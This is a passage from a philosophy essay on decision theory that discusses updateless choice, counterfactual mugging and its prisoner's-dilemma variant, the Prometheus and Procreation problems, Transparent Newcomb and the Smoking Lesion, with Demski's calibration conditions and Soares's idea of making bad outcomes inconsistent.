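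Research on belief gives the multi-agent reading some support. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, note that groups also suffer when their members' credences do not fit together, although nothing generally requires one person's credences to fit another's. They conclude that nothing generally requires one person's credences at different times to fit together either, though particular cases can require it. By the same reasoning, if Alice, Bob and Clare do badly as a group, that does not by itself show that Clare is at fault.

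The player might also excuse her refusal by saying that she would have bound herself to pay if she could. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way, arguing that it does not count against a theory if it leads to disaster only when people cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this claim has surprising implications in other debates and that we should reject it. If he is right, a player who refuses has to defend her present concerns rather than just blame the lack of a contract.

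### The case for paying

Abram Demski, who has written at length about updateless choice, answers the charge of circularity. People who are working out how to make decisions have not yet seen the coin land, and the description of the game includes both outcomes. For them, a policy of paying is worth $0.50 more per game than refusing. Alice's point of view is therefore not arbitrary, because anyone adopting a decision theory shares it. CDT and EDT agree about future games, so an agent that follows either theory and can change how it will decide later has a reason to become one that pays.

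This is a strong argument for resolving to pay in future. Chris Leong objects that it does not cover a player who is already in a game she had never considered. He also describes a version with higher stakes, in which she has to lose a hand after tails and the predictor would have saved her life after heads. Demski replies that this is still a good deal, because her life could just as well have been at stake. He allows that an agent may refuse a few such requests before it learns to accept them. But a person who faces only one request has no later games in which to benefit from the lesson.

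Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an example that needs no supernatural predictor. A player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to an opponent. The opponent knows how she thinks but cannot see her face. He then states a probability p that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to nothing. But if she always shows low cards, the opponent will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. Her expected loss is

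0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = $0.50

If she never shows a card, he will say 0.5, and she will lose $0.25 whichever card she has. So when she has a low card, she has to give up $0.25 for the sake of a high card she did not draw. Anyone who wants to be able to keep a secret faces choices like this. Most people keep secrets repeatedly among the same acquaintances, which gives them an ordinary reason to stay silent, but the card player plays only once and has no such reason.

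Nesov, commenting on *You’re Not One “You”*, suggests that an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy. If so, the woman who sees tails is only carrying out that decision, and there is no separate question about whose interests she should serve. But she still has the dollar and can keep it, so saying that she has nothing left to decide assumes that her policy has authority over her.

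She would have a different reason to pay if she could not tell whether she was real or simulated. Cooper and colleagues use such uncertainty to reconcile CDT with one-boxing, and the same method applies to the coin toss. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, the predictor forecasts the player's choice by simulating her seeing tails, and that if it lands tails, the predictor runs no simulation. Someone who seems to see tails is then equally likely to be the simulation or the real player. For a causal decision theorist who wants money for the real player, paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. This changes the problem, because she no longer knows that the coin landed tails, and she would lose this reason to pay if she did.

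### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Leong and a writer known as cousin_it independently devised a variant in which payers do better however the coin lands. The stranger asks for $1 after either result, and the player receives $2 if the predictor foresaw that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | +$1 | +$1 |
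| Pay only after heads | −$1 | +$2 |
| Pay only after tails | +$2 | −$1 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An updateless player pays in both cases and is certain to gain $1. A player who considers only the actual result, and treats what she would have done otherwise as fixed, never pays and gets nothing. With Nesov's sums, the difference is $9,900. The first player does better whichever way the coin lands, so the comparison requires no averaging over the two sides and avoids the objection that it uses Alice's measure.

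In the variant, a person's winnings in the actual world depend on what she would have done in situations she knows are not actual. This refutes one argument for refusing to pay, which is that a rational person can ignore what she would have done in such situations.

The variant does not refute the multi-agent reading. It consists of two copies of the original game, one in each direction. Clare's dollar still brings $2 to Bob and nothing to her, and whether she gets $2 depends on what Bob would do. If they are selfish strangers who decide independently, each is a dollar better off refusing, so both refuse and get nothing, when they could have had $1 each by paying. This is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody infers from that game that the two prisoners are the same person or should care about each other.

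Clare may also have a selfish reason to pay if her decision is evidence about Bob's. Let r be the probability that Bob would do whatever she does. Under EDT, paying is worth 2r − 1 dollars and refusing is worth 2(1 − r), so she should pay if r is above 0.75. Two versions of one person who face the same request, with only the coin flip different, could easily be that likely to make the same choice. But she would be paying to get $2 for herself, which is impossible in the original game, so she can consistently pay in the variant and refuse in the original.

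Leong responds by making the two sides less alike. Suppose the stranger asks for $1 after heads but $1.50 after tails. Paying in both cases still leaves the player better off either way, by $1 or $0.50, but she can no longer assume that she would answer both requests alike. Leong takes this to show that we should evaluate whole policies. The example does show that two versions of a player can need a policy to do well, but two strangers could need one too, and would have just as much reason to agree on it. Leong accepts that paying in the variant does not commit anyone to paying in the original, and that we could still describe the versions as separate agents with some link between their choices.

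### A shared purpose

Demski has also proposed a way to tell when a decision problem contains a single agent. He starts from how we recognise agents in nature. The parts of an animal work together; a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and its heart pumps blood. A decision problem may likewise contain several *decision points*, each consisting of a state of mind and the acts available in it. Demski suggests that they belong to one agent if they share a purpose. One possible test is that they are in conflict if some change in how they all decide would make at least one of them better off, by its own standards, and none worse off.

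The sophisticated Irene fails this test, since all her selves would prefer the 15 to the 6 she takes.

In the coin toss, whether refusing to pay passes depends on what the player cares about. If she wants money only in the actual world, switching from refusing to paying after tails would make her worse off, so refusing passes. If she cares equally about her winnings under heads and under tails, even after she has seen the coin land, then paying is better by her own standards both before and after the toss, so refusing fails.

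| The player cares about | Refusing in the original game | Never paying in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the actual world only | Passes | Fails |
| Money on both sides of the coin equally | Fails | Fails |

The test thus permits refusing to pay in the original game but not in the variant, where paying on both sides would benefit everyone. It does not require refusing in the original, because switching from paying to refusing would make Bob worse off.

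Passing the test is rather weak evidence of a shared purpose, though. Two enemies who bet a dollar against each other would count as having no conflict, because no change could benefit both. The selfish Clare passes for much the same reason, since Bob can gain only if she loses. Demski offers the test as one possible definition.

An alternative draws on his *Geometric UDT*, which adapts a solution to bargaining problems. It treats different hypotheses about what an agent values like parties to a negotiation. The fallback is what an agent who updates on the evidence would do. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over this fallback, with no party doing worse than the fallback.

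Someone who cares only about the actual world can count only money after heads if heads is actual, and only money after tails if tails is actual. In the original game, the fallback is to refuse, which yields 0 under both hypotheses. Paying would yield +2 under one and −1 under the other. Since −1 is below the fallback, she should refuse. In the variant, paying on both sides yields a gain of 1 under each hypothesis, for a product of 1 × 1 = 1. Paying on only one side yields −1 under one hypothesis, so the bargain rules it out, which the simpler test does not. Under the bargain, she should therefore pay on both sides.

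If the player has no such uncertainty, and values money in both outcomes of the coin flip whichever one happened, there is only one party, and she should pay under this method, as under ordinary UDT. Demski says he has not fully worked out this picture.

*Geometric UDT* gives an example in which the best policy depends on whether people care about what happens in other possible worlds. Designers build a machine that will learn whether people value rainbows or puppies, which are equally likely. Making the right thing is worth 100 if it is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies. If people care only about the actual world, the machine should make whatever it learns they value, for an expected value of 95. But suppose people who value rainbows would also want them made in the world where people value puppies, and people who value puppies would want them made in the rainbow world too. Always making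 rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, against 95 for following the evidence. An ordinary updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies. The bargain prevents this, because always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing.

A commenter objects that if people's values extend to both worlds, rainbows are the right answer because they are cheaper. Demski replies that people who in fact value puppies would be better off with the bargain. A technical weakness of the method is that it cannot improve on the fallback when two hypotheses attribute exactly opposite values to people, because any gain under one is a loss under the other.

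### How far back to stand

Someone who accepts the updateless argument still has to choose which earlier point of view to decide from. "Before the toss" seems to specify one only because the story begins there.

Another reader of Nesov's post imagines a second being, who rewards people who would refuse the stranger. With the smaller sums, suppose a player meets this being with probability q and the stranger with probability 1 − q, and the being gives her $2 if she would refuse the stranger. A policy of paying is worth 0.5(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth 2q, so paying is better only if q is below 0.2. The player should pay if she decides from the point of view she had just before the toss, when she already knew she had met the stranger, but she should refuse if she decides from an earlier point of view, when she thought q was 0.3.

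The same difficulty arises if the stranger uses a digit of π instead of a coin. An adult who knows that the first decimal digit is 1 would never have thought that a bet on it being even had a 50% chance of success, though a child might have. To treat the digit as uncertain, a person has to set aside arithmetic as well as a recent observation, and it is hard to say how much arithmetic they should forget.

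If we go back further, the chooser may not yet exist. Cooper and colleagues mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the player's DNA at birth. At any point in her life, a causal decision theorist would plan to take both boxes, because her plans can no longer affect the prediction. Only a plan made before her birth could affect it, and she did not exist then.

In one proposal, which Meacham discusses as *cohesive decision theory*, a person follows the plan that looks best by her initial credences, those she would have had before any evidence. This makes the point of view less arbitrary, but nobody remembers having such credences, so she has to reconstruct them. Demski and Garrabrant add that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. Real agents think of new possibilities over time, so an earlier self may have had no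 opinion about the game.

### Which agents count as the same one?

Even with a fixed point of view, the player has to know which agents it covers. These agents form a *reference class*, a group whose decisions we treat as a single decision.

In an exchange with Leong, cousin_it suggests that two agents belong to the same class if their aims never conflict, if they share an earlier self, or if a chain of such relations links them. Under this rule, the selves who see heads and tails are in the same class because both were once the player before the toss, but Bob and Clare are not, because they are separate, selfish people.

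Leong objects that chains can connect too many people. Suppose we treat earlier selves as the same if they could not tell their situations apart. In a large enough universe, there may be somebody whose experiences matched yours for a while and later, after some forgetting, matched a stranger's. That person would link you to the stranger, although your lives have nothing else in common. As with Chisholm's steps from Adam to Noah, each link seems acceptable, but together they join people whom nobody would have grouped together. The reply is that a common earlier self must be an actual ancestor from whom both agents definitely descend, not just someone whose experiences match.

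This stricter rule can make the answer depend on facts the player cannot check. The rule gives her a reason to pay only if she shares an earlier self with a winner. She does if her memories of agreeing to the game are accurate, but not if she came into existence a moment ago with false memories of agreeing. Cousin_it accepts that the rule is meant for simplified problems that specify everyone's history.

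A reference class also leaves open how much each member's gains should count, since it specifies only whose decisions go together. Suppose the class contains both the winner and the loser, but the player gives the winner's money a weight of 0.3. Paying is then worth $3 × 0.3 − $1 = −$0.10, so she should refuse.

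## When the choice affects whether the agent exists or faces the problem

The player in the coin toss exists whichever way the coin lands. Other problems include outcomes in which the chooser never existed, so the table has a cell with no beneficiary. Some problems, as described, can be faced only by agents who decide in a certain way.

### The Prometheus problem

In the essay *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a trustworthy being offers someone two boxes with $100 in each. She may take both boxes or just Box B. Before she chooses, the being tells her that a god called Prometheus made her. He had blueprints for many possible human embryos and created only those he expected to grow into people who would take just Box B in this situation. His predictions were good but not perfect, and nothing will happen to her if she takes both boxes.

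Suppose Prometheus is right 90% of the time about both kinds of people. The agent values existing at 1,000, each dollar at 1 and never existing at 0.

| | Prometheus creates her | Prometheus files her blueprint away | Expected value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | 1,100 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) | 990 |
| Take both boxes | 1,200 (10% likely) | 0 (90% likely) | 120 |

Before Prometheus decides, the one-box policy is worth 0.9 × 1,100 = 990 and the two-box policy is worth 0.1 × 1,200 = 120. But the agent already exists when she chooses, so her choice is between $100 and $200. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend taking the $200. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends taking only Box B if she evaluates policies from the point of view before her creation. She did not exist then, so the 990 is calculated using values she did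 not yet have.

A reader of the essay, Aris Katsaris, proposes a harsher version in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Suppose a life after mutilation is worth 200 and a life with the money is worth 1,500. Beforehand, the policy of choosing mutilation is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180, and the policy of taking the money is worth 0.1 × 1,500 = 150. Katsaris would take the money because he already knows he exists. An updateless chooser who values existence this highly has to accept the mutilation.

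The essay then argues that natural selection is in much the same position as Prometheus. We exist because our ancestors had children, so one-boxers should apparently have as many children as they can, however badly they must behave to do it. The author hopes readers will refute this. One reader replies that even if people make the same choice as their parents 95% of the time, anyone who exists already knows what her parents chose. Another objects that this reasoning would also justify taking both transparent boxes when the million is visible. A better reply is that Prometheus responded to a forecast of the agent's own decision, whereas natural selection makes no forecast. Her ancestors' success depended on how they behaved, often for reasons unlike hers.

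### What to write in the empty cell

The figure of 990 depends on entering 0 for never existing. If v is the value of her life apart from the money, the one-box policy is better whenever

0.9(v + 100) > 0.1(v + 200)

which holds if v is above −87.5. So even someone who sets no value on existing as such (v = 0) should take one box, because only people who exist can collect money. The zero treats a missing $100 as a loss, although nobody misses it.

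She could instead leave the cell blank, on the grounds that an outcome without her has no value for her, good or bad. If she then averages only over the worlds where she exists, one-boxing is worth 1,100 and two-boxing 1,200. The blank therefore favors two-boxing, whereas a zero favors one-boxing. If the blank means that never existing cannot be compared with anything, she cannot rank the policies at all, since each carries some chance that she never exists.

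A third way to fill the cell is with a preference about whole worlds. She exists now, and she can prefer worlds that contain her, just as Price's dying man could care about children he would not live to see. The essay gives the universe a higher score for having its author in it, but allows that other people would hate to stop existing yet not mind never having existed.

Such a preference may depend on who would have lived instead. One reader remarks that an impartial judge would not care about never having existed, because somebody else would presumably be alive and happy. Suppose that whenever Prometheus rejects her blueprint, he creates an equally happy person who takes only Box B, and that she values this person's life at 1,100, the same as her own. One-boxing is then worth 1,100 whatever Prometheus does. Two-boxing is worth 0.1 × 1,200 + 0.9 × 1,100 = 1,110, so she should take both boxes.

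### Is never existing worse for anyone?

A purely self-interested chooser who enters 0 for never existing seems to need the claim that never existing would have been bad *for her*, whereas a chooser with a preference about worlds does not. The argument against this claim is that if Prometheus had filed her blueprint away, there would have been nobody for whom things were worse. A defender can answer that she does exist, and can judge that her life is better for her than no life. The opponent will reply that if existing is better for her, never existing would have been worse for her, which again requires a person who would not have existed.

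The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses a related intuition, which Parfit expressed as "what is bad must be bad for someone". A more careful version is that one future is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody who exists in it. On this view, her absence alone cannot make a world worse, because she does not exist in that world. Some philosophers distinguish what is bad for a person from what makes her worse off. One could similarly say that being created was good for her without being better for her than the alternative, but the empty cell would still have no number.

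A theory that adds up everyone's wellbeing counts a nonexistent agent as 0, since a missing person adds nothing to the total. But such a theory also implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good, which Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. Entering 0 is therefore a disputed claim about value.

The Prometheus problem is consistent because Prometheus makes mistakes, so some two-boxers exist. Someone who only wants to get as much money as she can from now on should take both boxes. For someone who chooses policies from a standpoint before her creation, the problem is underspecified until we know who would live in the worlds where she doesn't exist and how she ranks those worlds.

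A reader suggests that Prometheus may have predicted her choice by simulating her. This would change the problem more deeply, because she might be the simulation and could no longer assume that she already exists outside it. If she thinks it 50% likely that she is the simulation, and counts the real woman's life as her own gain, one-boxing is better by at least 0.5 × 1,100 − 0.5 × 100 = 500, even under CDT.

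### Procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replaces Prometheus with a father. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory (FDT). The man would rather exist miserably than not at all. If FDT recommended staying childless, his father would probably have had no children, so FDT recommends that the man have children. A follower of causal decision theory treats his own birth as settled, stays childless and has a much better life.

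Suppose a childless life is worth 100, a life with children 10, and never existing 0. Suppose also that the father had a 95% chance of doing what FDT recommends. If FDT recommends having children, the son's expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If it recommends staying childless, his expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5. FDT therefore recommends having children, though it would recommend staying childless if the father's chance of following it were below 10/11, or about 91%.

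Defenders of FDT object that the case singles out their theory for a penalty, because the father follows FDT whatever theory the son follows. A son who follows CDT was born because his father took FDT's advice, which the son is free to ignore, so the two kinds of son do not really face the same problem. In an amended version, the father follows the same theory as his son.

| | The son follows FDT | The son follows CDT |
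|---|---|---|
| The father followed FDT | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |
| The father followed the son's theory | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |

The amendment is fair to both theories, and FDT now does better by the measure taken before birth. But among sons who exist, those who follow CDT still have lives worth 100 and those who follow FDT have lives worth 10. Which theory wins depends on whether we enter 0 for sons who were never born or leave them out. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in his original case. In the amended case there is one, but only for people who enter the 0. (If Kripke is right about the necessity of origin, no other man could have fathered the son instead.)

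A reader of Schwarz's discussion argues that the case leads to an infinite regress if the link between father and son is perfect. Each man has children because his own existence depended on the same choice, but the first man had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and the line would never have begun. Schwarz replies that he did not mean the link to be perfect. The line could also begin if the first man did not know he was the first, since under FDT he would then have the same reason to have children as everyone else.

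If the link is perfect, the amended case is inconsistent for any son who exists and stays childless. An imperfect link removes the inconsistency, but a son who judges policies from a standpoint before his birth then needs to know how reliable the link is and how he values never existing.

### An empty box that some players never see

Some agents can never face a particular problem, even if their existence is not in doubt. *Coherent Care* (Demski 2026) discusses a version of Transparent Newcomb, the variant of Newcomb's problem with see-through boxes, in which the player sees that the large box is empty. Suppose the small box always holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if the player would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty.

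The player looks and finds the large box empty. CDT and EDT recommend taking the $1,000 in the small box, since otherwise she gets nothing. UDT recommends leaving it, because players with that policy are the ones who find the large box full. They can then take both boxes, because the predictor considered only what they would do if the large box were empty. If the predictor is perfect, players with this policy get $1,001,000, and those who would take the small box when the large one is empty get $1,000.

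So a player who would leave the $1,000 never sees an empty box, and it is puzzling to ask what she would do if she saw one. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes the same puzzle in Parfit's hitchhiker. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who never pays cannot reach the city. Supposing that he is there creates a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, so we could "prove" both that he pays and that he does not.

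One repair is to let the predictor make occasional mistakes. If she is right 99% of the time, leaving the small box is worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 = $990,990, and taking it is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. Players who would leave the small box and players who would take it can now both find the other box empty. The drawback is that people might reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one.

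The essay favors separating the situation from the information the agent receives. A rule for choosing can include an entry for "I see an empty box" even if the agent will never use it, just as a hotel can have instructions for a fire that never breaks out. The predictor only needs to look up this entry. The essay notes that UDT already works much like this.

If the predictor is perfect, a player cannot see an empty box and leave the $1,000, but it still makes sense to ask which policy she should have. With a fallible predictor this can happen, and the old disagreement remains about whether she should act on her policy or on what she sees.

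### Smokers who do not fit the statistics

In the *Smoking Lesion*, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. Once we know whether someone has the lesion, we learn nothing more about their risk from whether they smoke. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion. All of them get cancer, and nobody else does. Of those with the lesion, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100.

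With these figures, about 69% of smokers have the lesion but only 3% of non-smokers do. According to the usual analysis, EDT recommends refraining, because the expected value is 10 − 69 = −59 given smoking and −3 given refraining. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking adds 10 whether or not one has the lesion.

Suppose everybody follows CDT. Then everybody smokes, 20% of smokers have the lesion, and the original statistics are false. As Demski points out, someone who knows she follows CDT cannot believe both that the statistics are true and that they apply to people like her.

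EDT may not recommend refraining either. According to the *Tickle Defence*, the lesion affects people's choices through something they can notice, such as a craving. A woman who feels the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and giving in to it adds no further evidence. EDT then recommends smoking, as CDT does.

### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski long set the Smoking Lesion aside as badly defined. But Transparent Newcomb, which also excludes certain agents, had always seemed well defined to him. To explain the difference, he distinguishes two things people call a decision problem.

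A *decision point* is a state of mind together with the acts available in it. The state of mind includes probabilities and utilities, and for CDT also beliefs about causes. A *decision procedure* takes a decision point and returns an act. A *decision problem*, in Demski's sense, takes a whole decision procedure and returns a history of what happens, with a utility:

decision procedure → (world, utility)

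In Transparent Newcomb, for example, the problem first runs the player's procedure on the decision point "the large box is empty". If the result is "leave the small box", it fills the large box. It then runs the procedure again on what the player actually sees. The problem can run the procedure at several decision points, but it has no access to how the procedure works.

A decision point can be internally consistent even if no agent of the relevant kind would ever reach it. The smoker's probabilities obey all the usual rules, and so do those of the player with the empty box. To find out whether an agent fits a problem, we have to run the problem with that agent's procedure and compare the results with what the agent believed. Demski offers two ways to compare them.

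*Observation calibration* applies to problems in which each use of the procedure comes with an observation O, and the agent remembers nothing from earlier uses. For every claim X, the agent's probability must match the true one:

P_agent(X) = P(X | O)

If O never actually happens, the condition makes no demand. The agent's estimates of utility must be accurate in a similar way.

Suppose a perfect predictor considers what the player would do on seeing the large box empty. If she would leave the small box, the predictor fills the large one, and she sees that it is full and correctly believes so. She never sees an empty box, so what she would have believed about one doesn't matter. If she would take the small box, she sees an empty large box and correctly believes that it is empty, so the problem is calibrated for both kinds of player.

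The Smoking Lesion fails this test for followers of CDT. In the problem, they believe that 69% of smokers have the lesion, but when we run it, they all smoke, and the true figure is 20%.

Observation calibration requires someone who is certain to smoke to give refraining a probability of zero, which leaves EDT unable to evaluate refraining. One of Demski's solutions is to assume that everybody's hand occasionally slips. If the slips are independent of the lesion, 20% of those who refrain by accident have it, the same as among smokers. EDT can then compare the two options, and it recommends smoking.

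*Subjective-state calibration* replaces the separate observation with the agent's whole state of mind. The probabilities in that state must match the facts across the occasions when it occurs, including those that the predictor only imagines. Transparent Newcomb now fails this condition for the player who would leave the small box. The predictor imagines her believing that the large box is empty, then fills it, so the imagined belief is false.

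Demski repairs this by giving the imagined player the weaker belief "I seem to see an empty box" and an accurate probability that she is imaginary. Someone who would leave the small box should then be certain that she is imaginary whenever she seems to see the large one empty. Someone who would take the small box might think there is a 50% chance that she is imaginary, since the predictor imagines the scene once and it really happens once. But that figure depends on how we count occasions, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Demski considers it a disadvantage that the definition requires choosing a way to count.

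| | Observation calibration | Subjective-state calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, player would leave the small box | Calibrated | Not calibrated without the repair |
| Transparent Newcomb, player would take the small box | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Smoking Lesion, follower of CDT | Not calibrated | Not calibrated |

The choice between the conditions affects which theory looks best. Observation calibration allows a predictor to imagine an agent with false beliefs, and UDT does best on average in such problems. Subjective-state calibration gives agents enough information to choose well by their present beliefs. Demski leans towards observation calibration because it appears to cover more cases, but he admits that UDT then needs probabilities from before any observation, which the problem does not supply, whereas CDT and EDT need only the decision point.

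Even after the repair, accurate beliefs do not settle whose winnings a possibly imaginary player should count, as with Neal's simulated chooser. (Demski's test for a shared purpose would apply to the imagined player as well as the real one.)

The Smoking Lesion is therefore inconsistent if its statistics describe people who all follow CDT and know it. We can repair it by saying that most people in the statistics decide in some other way, and that the chooser knows this. The 69% then no longer applies to her, and she should smoke.

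### Making a bad outcome inconsistent

Demski credits his main idea to Nate Soares, who sets it out in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In one of his examples, a woman can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking her brain and making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if that happens she will need a $1,000 check-up. She also knows that she will take the $100 if and only if a ray strikes.

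If she follows EDT, she expects taking the $100 to lose her $900 overall, so she takes the $1. She takes the $100 only if a ray makes her, so the description is true of her. If she follows CDT or FDT, she takes the $100 without being struck by a ray, so the description is false. Soares concludes that whether a problem is consistent depends on the agent in it, and that the point of choosing well is to make bad futures impossible.

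A second example shows how a choice can affect whether the agent faces the problem without affecting the past. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay.

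| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

When the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying, because payment would show that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, and the case for refusing is strong. Her policy affects when the letter comes but not whether the house has termites, so if the chance of termites is t, a policy of refusing saves an average of $1,000 × (1 − t). The problem is consistent both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse.

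The correspondent remains uneasy, because a woman who holds the letter and pays must be in a house without termites. Soares suggests that she treat herself as not yet sure whether her situation is consistent. Schwarz rejects a similar suggestion about blackmail, that someone who refuses to pay may be only a hypothetical version of himself. He replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He is right about anyone who actually holds a letter, but the woman can refuse to pay without accepting either suggestion. She can compare the policies of paying and refusing, or just note that paying wouldn't get rid of any termites.

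Demski usually counts it in a decision procedure's favour if it can never face a certain problem, since we can hardly blame it for mistakes it will never make. But he allows that making a situation impossible is not always good. For example, a traveller stranded in the desert who would never pay for a ride dies there if the driver predicts this perfectly and refuses to take him to the city.

### Advice for people who misjudge themselves

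In a passage from *Causal Decision Theory* that Demski quotes, David Lewis accepts that the Tickle Defence shows that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he sees no reason to limit decision theory to fully rational agents. He thinks we can still ask what a partly rational person should do, and whether her way of deciding will lead her to the right choice.

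Demski sees this as the attitude of someone giving advice. A designer would not deliberately give an agent false beliefs about itself, and it seems unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then complain about its answer. He accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken, and would deal with this by studying how they learn about their own behaviour. He would keep calibration as a requirement for problems that leave learning out.

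Lewis's position is more convincing about advice. A woman in the Smoking Lesion may follow CDT without realising it and believe that the smoking statistics describe her. She still has to decide whether to smoke, and we can tell her that smoking will not give her cancer. Demski's position is more convincing about comparing theories by their results. We cannot use the problem's cancer rates to judge how followers of CDT fare, because their own behaviour would make those rates false.

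### Does a predicted agent have anything to decide?

Soares's correspondent suspects that many problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent. One example is *Death in Damascus*. Death has perfectly predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. If the man follows CDT, whichever city he expects to be in looks more dangerous than the other. So either Death can miss him, he is wrong about where he will go, or he fails to do what seems best given his beliefs.

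Soares answers that this relies on CDT's account of what is best. Under FDT, the man should suppose that Death will find him in either city, so he should stay in Damascus and save himself the journey. The problem has an answer for a follower of FDT, but its description is inconsistent for a man who follows simple CDT, foresees his own choice correctly and always acts on his latest calculation. We could make it consistent for him by letting Death make mistakes.

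Coelho (2026) makes a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. If we know that we will do what we think best, and know what that is, we can work out what an accurate predictor foresaw and act accordingly. To avoid this, we have to give up some of that knowledge or the predictor's accuracy, and Coelho thinks the result is no longer truly Newcomb's problem. This seems too strict. People who are still deliberating normally don't know what they will conclude, and the standard description does not include the assumption that they do.

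A more general worry concerns any choice that earlier events have settled. Pruss (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*, argues that someone who is sure that determinism is true cannot consistently deliberate, because she would have to compare two options when the value of one is undefined. He concludes that CDT requires agents who disbelieve in determinism. He concludes only that determinism rules out *informed* rational choice, not that it rules out all rational choice. The same worry arises in the amended version of Procreation. If the link is perfect and the son exists, his father had children, so the son will too, and there seems to be nothing for him to decide.

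Soares replies that any deterministic procedure for choosing has to consider acts it will not perform. For example, someone with a copy of a chess program can predict its next move perfectly, but the program still has to compare that move with others, and it might play a worse one if it did not. Similarly, a prediction of a person's choice can be correct because she will weigh her options, and it does not remove the need for her to weigh them.

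This answers the charge that a predicted agent has nothing to decide, but it does not fully answer Pruss. The agent still needs to know what to suppose about an act that the past has ruled out, and CDT and FDT differ on this. When the existing son considers staying childless, he supposes under CDT that his father had him anyway, and under FDT that he was never born. If the link between his choice and his father's is perfect, neither supposition describes a life he could have.
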